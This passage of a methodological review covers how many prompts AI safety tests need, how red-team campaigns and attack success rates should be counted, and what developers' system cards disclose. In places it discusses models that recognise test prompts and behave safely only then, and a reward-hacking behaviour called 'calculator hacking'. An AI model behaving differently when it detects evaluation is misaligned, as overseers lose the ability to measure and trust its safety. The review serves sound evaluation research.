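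Medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it to bound the frequency of side effects that never appeared in their trials. The same review warns that the rule can overstate how often an unseen side effect occurs. Because the rule gives an upper bound rather than an estimate, a model that never misbehaves gets the same 0.57% as one that sometimes misbehaves but happened not to during the test.

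The exact method also works when a test finds a few failures. If the test finds k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. This is the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound. In a test of 520 prompts, one failure instead of none raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%.

Engineers use the same calculation to plan tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes a method in which they choose a reliability target and a confidence level, then calculate how many runs without a failure would demonstrate that reliability. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure. A planner should also calculate how often a good model would pass. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of passing this test. Allowing one failure in 473 prompts keeps the bound at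 1% and raises that model's chance of passing to 92%.

Testers have to set the number of allowed failures before the test. Suppose a developer patches each failure it finds, reruns the test with new prompts, and stops at the first clean result. If the patches fix only the prompts that failed, a model with a 1% harm rate has about a 5% chance of passing each 299-prompt run and about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five runs.

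### Why showing an improvement takes thousands of prompts

Say the old model's harm rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.5%. The comparison formula from the first section gives

n = 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 4,665

or 4,670 prompts per model without rounding 2.8. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs the observed difference to exceed 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, and that lowers the number to 3,679. Kaur reports the same two figures. Ruling out a rate of 1% for a single model took 299 prompts.

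The comparison is harder because the difference is small relative to the noise in both measurements. With 520 prompts each, one model would give about five harmful answers and the other about three. The standard error of the difference would be 0.53 percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself.

A test with no failures may still not show an improvement. If the old model gives 5 harmful answers in 520 prompts and the new one gives none, Fisher's exact test has a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. The developer can report an upper bound of 0.57% for the new model, but can't claim at the usual 5% level that it is safer than the old one. Using the same prompts for both models wouldn't change this, because an exact paired test on five disagreements, all in one direction, also gives about 0.06. Pairing does help in a larger study, cutting the requirement from 4,670 prompts to about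 1,560 in the best case, where every prompt that gets a harmful answer from the new model also gets one from the old model.

### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper bound leaves open how much more confident a developer should be after a clean result. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. She compares an elevated harm rate p_u with an acceptable rate p_s = r × p_u, and mostly sets r at 0.5 because safety reports commonly claim that a harm rate has halved. For a clean result the ratio is

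Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.073, so a 50% prior probability of elevated risk falls to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the same prior falls only to 44%.

To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

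The costs of the two possible errors determine τ. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost once the odds of elevated risk are at or below 1/L. If the prior odds are O₀, the clean result must therefore supply a factor of

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

A regulator who considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, needs τ = 0.01. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, that takes 915 prompts with no failures. A developer who weighs the two harms the same way but starts from odds of 1 to 9 needs only 478. The two may well disagree about the prior, and the test can't resolve that disagreement.

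All the sample sizes in Kaur's table of claims follow from these formulas, applied at four elevated harm rates, with r = 0.5 where the calculation uses an acceptable rate.

| Claim after a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has some 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of elevated risk have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
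| A model at this rate had under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Rarer harms require proportionally more prompts, so any limit on the number of prompts implies a harm rate below which a clean result can't achieve the chosen τ. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 independent prompts. A clean result can then halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. It can cut the odds a hundredfold only if the rate is above about one in 11,000. For rarer harms, she wants developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

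The inverse relation is solid, but the limit of 100,000 trials is a guess about budgets. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations at OpenAI. If its trials were independent, a test that large would move the boundary for halving the odds to about one in 940,000.

A more practical problem is that the table assumes the clean result has already happened. A model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only a 10% chance of giving 458 clean answers in a row, and a 1% chance of giving 915. A developer should therefore plan to count failures instead of relying on a clean run. The acceptable model would fail 15 times in 3,000 prompts on average, and that result also cuts the odds about a hundredfold.

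This also affects Kaur's most surprising claim, that above a certain harm rate a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this holds above an elevated rate of 0.13%. At 1%, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But at 1% the single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because a model with the elevated rate would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur mentions this reversal, which begins at about 0.27%. Only between 0.13% and 0.27% is the clean result stronger evidence than a failure that favours the elevated rate.

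A single failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean result when the question is whether the model can produce a particular dangerous output at all. If the test would wrongly report a failure one time in 20, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 20, while a clean result barely changes them if failures are rare. A developer worried about one catastrophic output should therefore take a confirmed failure seriously, no matter how many clean answers the model also gave.

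### What counts as one trial

All these calculations depend on n, the number of independent trials. For a fixed list of unrelated prompts, each prompt is a trial. Prompts built from the same template are correlated and carry less information, as the design effect showed. When an expert red-teamer adjusts each attempt based on the last, the attempts depend on each other much more strongly. Kaur argues that a hundred such probes in one campaign are one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

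The conclusion can depend heavily on whether the unit is a prompt or a campaign. Suppose ten red-teamers each make 100 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are treated as 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 0.3%, but if they are treated as ten campaigns, the bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 26%. With a single unsuccessful campaign, that bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative. The campaign is the right unit if the developer fears a determined attacker, who will also keep adjusting.

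Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can mix two units, prompts and answers. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had tried 328 harmful prompts and judged the response harmful for four of them. According to Kaur, the card also records that Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive answers, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers. If each flagged prompt had at least one, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all answers. Answers to the same prompt were also correlated, since one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

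For AI agents, the unit of interest may be a long task with many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), written independently of Kaur's work, examines what a clean result on the separate steps of a task shows about the whole task. It reanalyses a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models started from prepared states at each of four milestones and failed all ten runs at every milestone.

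If the success probability p is the same at every milestone, an agent with p = 8.8% has a 2.5% chance of failing forty times in a row. An agent that loses all its progress after any failure must pass four milestones in a row. The chance of doing so within B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in any order, and the same forty failures support a 1% limit for at most 10 attempts. Equal success probabilities are the worst case for both bounds.

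Both numbers assume that the agent's chance of passing a step is never higher in real use than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this assumption, and it fails if the steps share a hidden cause. For example, if some users have a tool that makes every step succeed, the steps succeed or fail together, and multiplying their probabilities badly understates the risk. The model also assumes that no shortcut skips a milestone.

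### Why a clean result needs a positive control

If a red-team test finds no failures, the model may be safe, or the test may have been unable to find the harm. Medical reviewers face the same ambiguity, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

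Kaur extends her likelihood ratio to any test procedure by replacing the harm rates with q₁, the chance that the procedure elicits harm from a model with elevated risk, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one:

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If dangerous models fail on 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five campaigns that find no failure divide the odds by less than eight. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a procedure with a high attack success rate is informative only if it succeeds much more often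 against dangerous models than against acceptable ones.

To measure q₁, evaluators can run the red team against a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If the red team rarely elicits the behaviour from the control, failing to elicit it from the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability. A procedure that succeeds against the control in one campaign in ten would still have a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row against a model with the full capability.

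The control's sample size matters too. If nine of ten campaigns succeed, the exact 95% interval for q₁ runs from 55% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of two instead of nine. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which is conservative because it understates the evidence.

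The scoring also needs checking. If the judge, human or AI, recognises only half of the harmful answers, finding no failures on 520 prompts puts an upper bound of about 1.15% on the true harm rate, instead of 0.57%. Evaluators can measure how many harmful answers the judge recognises by giving it answers that experts have already found harmful.

### When attack success rates can be compared

The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that succeed under a stated scoring rule. Developers use it to claim that one model is safer than another, and researchers use it to claim that one attack is stronger than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a comparison is sound only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities accurately.

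The success rates of two attacks aren't comparable when the scoring rules differ. In one published comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 answers per request and picked the one most likely to be harmful. For the older attack, they scored a single answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the reported difference can't show which attack is stronger.

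The way answers are sampled and scored can greatly change the measured success rate, even without an attack. One study reported a 31% success rate for 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated it with 50 answers per request at a more random setting, counted a request as successful if any answer was harmful, and got 83%. They used a judge that was not identical to the original study's, but expected the two to agree on most answers. Both kinds of score can be useful, since one answer per request approximates an ordinary user and many answers approximate a persistent one, but a comparison between two models has to use the same kind for both.

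Accurate measurement can fail even when the rules match. If α is the true success rate, the average measured rate is

(true-positive rate × α) + [false-positive rate × (1 − α)]

The formula gives the size of the false difference when a judge's errors differ between two models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. False positives matter most when harm is rare. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless answers from one model and 1% from the other, the measured rates will be about 0.65% and 1.45%, making one model look more than twice as safe as the other.

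Some requests in a red-team test may not be harmful. One benchmark had a category of ten requests about political activities, and the study that used it reported attack success rates above 80% for two OpenAI models. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the requests against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. A model that answers the allowed or borderline requests may be doing what its developer wants.

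### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may answer billions of queries after release, so failures too rare for a test to observe may still cause harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small sample. They estimate the probability, however small, that each query draws the harmful behaviour, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

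Their method converts each query's probability p of drawing a harmful answer into a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that among the riskiest queries the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. A straight line through these two points means that −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast chance is then about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

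In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look further, but too imprecise to certify a model. Most of the tests used the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for all the ways a model could give the same information.

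The forecast assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data and that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. A sample of a few hundred may not reach the part of the distribution where the line begins. The second assumption excludes attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over a range of up to three orders of magnitude and did not study a change in the kind of query.

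A developer may also worry about failures no one has thought of. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next output contains a type of failure not yet seen. The Good–Turing method estimates this from the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If eight failure types each appear once in 1,000 test sessions, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new type is about 0.8%.

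Li and colleagues turn the idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. This avoids the false assurance of rerunning a test until it shows no failures. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) instead bounds the probability of the most common unseen type, which is lower than the combined probability of all unseen types when there are several.

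The bound assumes that test inputs are independent draws from real use and that someone can tell whether a failure is new. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where test inputs differ from real ones in a known way, and to cases where the judge is cheap but imperfect. Their bound covers the frequency of new failures but not their severity. A limit of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for a coding agent that formats a file wrongly, but not for one that deletes a database.

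### What more prompts cannot fix

A test that finds no failures, however many prompts it uses, places no limit on the harm rate in real use unless the test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur proves this with a hypothetical kind of request that always produces harm, makes up almost all real use, and is almost absent from the test. The test will very probably find no failures, whatever its size, but the model will nearly always cause harm in real use.

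Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That is unsurprising for sets designed to represent attacks, and Kaur acknowledges that they might still resemble what real attackers send. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none.

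Williams and colleagues avoid artificial prompts by replaying real conversations. They take anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next answer. They use the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Across 20 types of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the rates observed later (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

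The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of a behaviour called "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that did not behave as they do in ChatGPT, so more conversations wouldn't have fixed it. The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and it covers only one answer at a time. The study excluded conversations with ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and other companies' software.

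Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model detects 90% of test prompts and behaves safely whenever it does. Only 52 of 520 prompts then provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. If the model detects every test prompt, the result gives no bound. The positive control doesn't solve this, because the reference model may not hide its behaviour in the way the new model does. In that case q₁ is too high, and the clean result is weaker evidence than it appears.

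Replaying real conversations helps here too. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. But the method can find only harms that past conversations would trigger. Those conversations may include few or no examples of a rare, deliberate attack, so testers still have to construct such attacks and show with a positive control that the attacks would have worked on a dangerous model.

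## What guidance asks for and what papers and system cards report

An evaluator can report an error bar without having planned the test. Suppose a developer would delay a release if the model's harm rate were 1% or more, but tests the model on only 50 prompts and sees no failures. The developer can correctly report a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the harm rate, but no result on 50 prompts could have ruled out a rate of 1%, because that takes at least 299. This test would satisfy a rule that only requires confidence intervals, while a rule that requires planning would have made the developer write down the 1% threshold and calculate the 299 prompts before starting.

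### Guidance from governments

The US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at AI developers, AI deployers and outside testing firms. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and invites comments until 31 March.

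The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 deals with sample size partly through the number of times a model attempts each test item. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it presents this number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. For statistical analysis, the draft separates the variation between a model's repeated answers from the variation due to the choice of items, as Miller does, which helps an evaluator report how uncertain a score is. (NIST covers statistical models in a separate publication, AI 800-3.) But an evaluator can trade cost against uncertainty without naming an effect of concern, for instance by running as many trials as the budget allows and reporting the standard error.

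The Princeton researchers want NIST to require repeated runs instead of leaving them optional, because two AI agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which its developer can then fix or block, while the other fails unpredictably on different tasks each time. In their own study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

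However, five runs provide little information about any single task. If an agent succeeds all five times, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 55%. Showing a success rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level takes 59 successes without a failure. Averages over many tasks are more precise, so five runs per task may be enough to compare models overall, depending on the difference the evaluator needs to detect. The comment does not discuss statistical power.

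Power does appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of government AI institutes that includes those of the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guidance in July as the network's first best-practice document. The guidance builds on AI 800-2, which it still cites in the initial draft version. Like AI 800-2, it is advice, and it is written for outside evaluators.

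The network tells evaluators choosing a benchmark that the number of items affects power, which they can assess with a power analysis. It later advises them to choose a number of items and trials that balances power against the budget. It doesn't set a target for power in either passage, or ask evaluators to state what size of effect would matter. It does want them to specify an evaluation's purpose before they develop or run it, and to include that purpose in their report. Evaluators could naturally state the size of effect that would matter alongside the purpose.

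FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale AI produced the benchmark with CAISSI, the renamed NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2, and tested about 30 models on it. The models were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%.

If the questions are independent and two models disagree on 30% of them, the bound from Zhuang and colleagues gives a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points. The benchmark is therefore large enough to separate the best models from an average one, but detecting a 3-point difference between two leading models would take about 2,600 questions. An evaluator can calculate this in a minute before running the benchmark, and can then choose another benchmark or make a more modest claim.

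The scope of the network's advice excludes many of the tests that matter most for safety, including red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of uplift, which measure how much more people can do with an AI model than with ordinary tools. It also excludes the interpretation of results, such as what it means when a test finds no problem. For uplift studies, the network refers readers to separate guidance from the research institute RAND. NIST has also started work on uplift studies and requested comments on a draft in a notice of 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

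The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over from the test to the real world, and internal validity means that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it. A developer could reasonably count sample size as part of internal validity, since a difference that chance could easily produce supports no conclusion. But a developer cannot tell from these three terms alone how large a difference its test should be able to detect.

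### Reporting templates from researchers

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) proposed a more detailed format for reporting evaluations in *Evaluation Cards*, which combines public information about models, benchmarks and test runs into a single searchable record. To decide what an evaluation report should contain, they pre-registered a literature review, selected 52 papers from 748 candidates and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

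Reuel and colleagues' framework includes pre-registration, protocols and pilot runs, but their cards directly cover only items likely to appear in published documents. They leave commitments made before a test to linked systems such as pre-registration registries, because they worry that evaluators would abandon a format with too many fields to fill in by hand. They call the cards a "permissive reporting standard", in which a partly completed card is still useful.

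This is a sensible way to get a format adopted, but it does little to encourage planning. The cards already flag missing settings, such as the sampling temperature. Flagging missing sample-size plans too would show readers which evaluators had published one, without requiring anyone to do so.

The first results suggest that basic details are often missing. Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric were missing at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. When both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported scores, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

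When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings or chance could explain these differences. On a benchmark like Miller's 198-question example, with one answer per question, two runs of the same model would differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time. Readers need both the settings and the standard errors to tell which explanation applies.

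*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a card for studies of people working with AI systems. It advises researchers who use quantitative methods to recruit enough participants for sufficient statistical power. The card's five questions cover what the researchers evaluate, how, with whom, for how long, and how they validate the evaluation. But the card has no separate entry for power or for the reason behind the sample size, so a researcher can complete it by stating the number of participants without justifying it.

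One of their own examples is a study of AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles to journalists, in which 12 professional journalists tried it and an older tool. The completed card gives the number of participants, their profession, the length of the sessions and the fact that the researchers varied the order of the tools, but not how large a difference the study could detect with 12 people. If such a study asked each person which tool they preferred, at least 10 of the 12 would have to choose the same one for a two-sided test to be significant. If 75% of all journalists preferred the new tool, the study would have a 39% chance of detecting that preference.

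A study of 12 people can still be worth running, because it can detect a very large effect and interviews can show why a tool fails. Ma and colleagues report that the AngleKindling study found that the new tool outperformed the old one, but a null result from the same design would have meant very little.

### A template that includes the detectable effect

Kaur proposes a template that does cover planning. A developer would complete it for every model and every category of harm before supporting a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) with a red-team test that found no failures. The template has 22 fields. The table lists those most relevant to sample size and adds when an evaluator could complete each one.

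| Field | What the evaluator must give | When it can be known |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | Prompt, campaign or replication | Before the test |
| Sample size | Exact number of independent trials in that unit | Before the test |
| Minimum detectable effect | A value set in advance | Before the test |
| Power | Power to detect that effect, and whether the test is one-sided | Before the test |
| Evidentiary threshold (τ) | The threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Before the test |
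| Correlation within groups of prompts | An estimate from the run, or an upper limit | After the test, or before it as a limit |
| Number of failures | Exact count, in the same unit as the sample size | After the test |
| Upper confidence bound | Exact 95% bound, plus one that allows for correlation | After the test |

Kaur labels the power field "observed power", but she means power to detect the effect chosen in advance, so Hoenig and Heisey's objection to power computed from the observed result does not apply.

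Completing these fields would make the limits of a small test clear. Suppose a developer sends 520 prompts to each of two models and expects the old one to give harmful answers to 1% of them. A one-sided test would have 80% power to detect a rise to about 3.2%, so the developer would have to report that the test would probably miss a doubling to 2%. A reader could then ask whether a doubling would have changed the release decision.

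The template has two weaknesses as a planning tool. First, it requires the minimum detectable effect to be set in advance but not justified, so a developer could choose an effect to fit the sample available, a practice known as the "sample size samba". Second, the timing is loose. Kaur separately recommends that developers pre-register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on a release, but a developer could do so after seeing the test results.

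The template would also take more work than Kaur suggests when she writes that none of its fields needs data a laboratory does not already have. Two of the fields, the red team's success rate against an acceptable model and the distance between test prompts and real attacks, are hard to measure, as she acknowledges elsewhere. A developer could start with the planning fields, which need only assumptions and arithmetic.

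The template is one researcher's proposal, and no developer has to use it. Kaur also wants independent evaluators to check whether a test has enough power for the claim it is meant to support. They could help most by checking the design before the test, while the developer can still add prompts.

### What benchmark papers report

The largest review of benchmark papers covered here is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

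Only 16.0% of the 445 papers (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other 84% reported scores without showing how much they could vary by chance. Readers could often calculate a rough confidence interval from the score and the number of items, but they would need the individual results to account for clustering or pairing.

The figure depends on how consistently the reviewers classified the papers. One reviewer coded each paper, a second mapped the answers onto a simpler list of options, and the first checked the mapping. Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes/no question, 0.524 means that two reviewers agree on 76% of papers.

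That average covers many questions that require judgement, such as whether experts dispute a definition. Reviewers probably agreed more often on whether a paper contained a confidence interval or a test. Even if they overlooked a third of the papers that had one and counted none by mistake, the true share would be 24% instead of 16%, and most papers would still lack any statistical comparison.

The review also has limits as evidence about safety testing. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, about 36, measured alignment, the category that includes properties such as harmlessness, so the share of safety benchmarks with error bars could be quite different. The papers are academic publications that introduce a benchmark, and developers may analyse their results differently when they use one to decide on a release. The review stops in 2024, the year Miller published his recommendations, so it can't show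 whether they changed anything.

Bean and colleagues also found that few benchmarks meet the assumption of random sampling behind Miller's formulas. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Others chose items deliberately to cover a range of topics, or took every item that met certain criteria.

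A benchmark whose questions are chosen by hand can represent a subject better than one whose questions are chosen at random, especially if it is small. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-designed benchmark can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. They give the example of a mathematics exam written for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance with larger numbers. Adding questions from similar exams would not fix this. However, a small benchmark gives a wide confidence interval even if its questions are well chosen.

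### What developers disclose

AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through before release. Kaur examined nine technical reports and cards for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. She looked for harm rates based on a yes/no judgement and checked whether readers could see the exact numbers of failures and trials.

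Only one result in the nine documents gave both numbers. It must be the Claude 2 model card's four flagged prompts out of 328, since that card is among the nine and Kaur confirms that both numbers are exact. None of the documents reported how strongly the answers were correlated.

Without exact counts, readers can't calculate how uncertain a harm rate is. A rate of 1% could mean one failure in 100 prompts (exact 95% interval 0.03% to 5.4%) or 10 failures in 1,000 (0.5% to 1.8%). A developer that regards 3% as unacceptable could be reassured by the larger test but not by the smaller one.

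Missing information about correlation can matter as much. The Claude 2 test produced 1,640 answers, five for each prompt. If answers to the same prompt were uncorrelated, the effective sample size would be 1,640. If they were always identical, it would be 328, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 550. Kaur proposes reporting the unit of analysis and either the correlation or the effective sample size.

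She calls her review preliminary and plans to publish a fuller audit separately. She does not describe how she searched the documents or say whether anyone repeated the search. The sample is also small. Even if the nine documents were a random selection of all such disclosures, finding no report of correlation in any of them would leave a 95% upper bound of 28% on the share that report it.

The documents also can't show how developers reported their tests in late 2026, because they date from 2023 to May 2025. The review does establish that several major developers released important models without giving outsiders the figures needed to judge how precise the harm rates were.

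In Kaur's view, organisations that test models or set rules for testing pay more attention to whether a model stays safe when an attacker rewords a request than to whether the sample is large enough. She names METR (which evaluates the capabilities of new models), the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. She does not present the comparison behind this judgement, so it is weaker evidence than her count of the nine documents.

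### Error bars are not a count of plans

The 16.0% from Bean and colleagues measures how researchers compared results, Kaur's count concerns the numbers researchers published, and Reuel and colleagues measured whether a report contained the settings needed to repeat a test. None of these reviews measured how many evaluators justified their sample size before testing, so the share of evaluations with a planned sample size could be close to zero or considerably higher.

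The share of papers with planned samples is probably lower than the 16.0% with error bars. A researcher who has planned for a statistical test will normally run it, but a researcher can also collect as many questions as the budget allows, compute a standard error at the end and be counted in the 16.0%. This is an inference from how people work, not a finding. Nor is 16.0% a strict upper limit, since a researcher could calculate the necessary number of questions and then publish only the average scores.

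For a direct count, reviewers would instead have to check whether the evaluator stated an effect of concern, derived the sample size from it, allowed for correlated trials, and recorded all this before collecting data. They should separately record evaluators who could not choose the number of items because they used an existing benchmark, but who calculated its minimum detectable effect in advance.

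Reviewing the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues collected would give a useful estimate of how many such papers had a planned sample size. If the true share were 5%, the review would measure it to within about 2 percentage points. Coding mistakes would be a larger concern. If reviewers wrongly credited 2% of the remaining papers with a plan, the measured share would rise from 5% to nearly 7%, so a second reviewer should check every paper that appears to have one.

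## Recalculated power of benchmarks, red-team suites and agent tests

A test can have enough items to detect an effect reliably even if nobody planned its sample size. To check, a researcher takes the number of items in the test, assumes an effect size, and calculates how often the test would detect an effect that large. The assumed effect has to come from outside the result being examined, because power calculated from the observed effect adds no information beyond the p-value. Researchers have made these calculations for older language benchmarks and sets of safety prompts, and the published results of recent agent tests are detailed enough for the same calculation.

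### Language benchmarks in 2020

Card and colleagues examined three common kinds of evaluation in language processing: accuracy on benchmarks, automatic scores for machine translation, and human ratings. For accuracy, they looked mainly at GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which developers then competed for the highest score.

Competing models answer the same GLUE items, so the standard test is McNemar's, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. To simulate it, a researcher must assume a true difference in accuracy and a rate at which the models agree. Card and colleagues estimated both from past results. They collected 119 comparisons and 57 claims of a new best score from 14 papers, and fitted a regression that predicts the typical improvement from the task and the baseline model's accuracy. A second regression, based on the answers of 10 strong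 models, predicts how often two models agree. They then calculated the minimum detectable effect at 80% power for a new model compared with the best one of May 2020.

| Task | Items | Average claimed improvement (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 | 94.5 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 97.2 |
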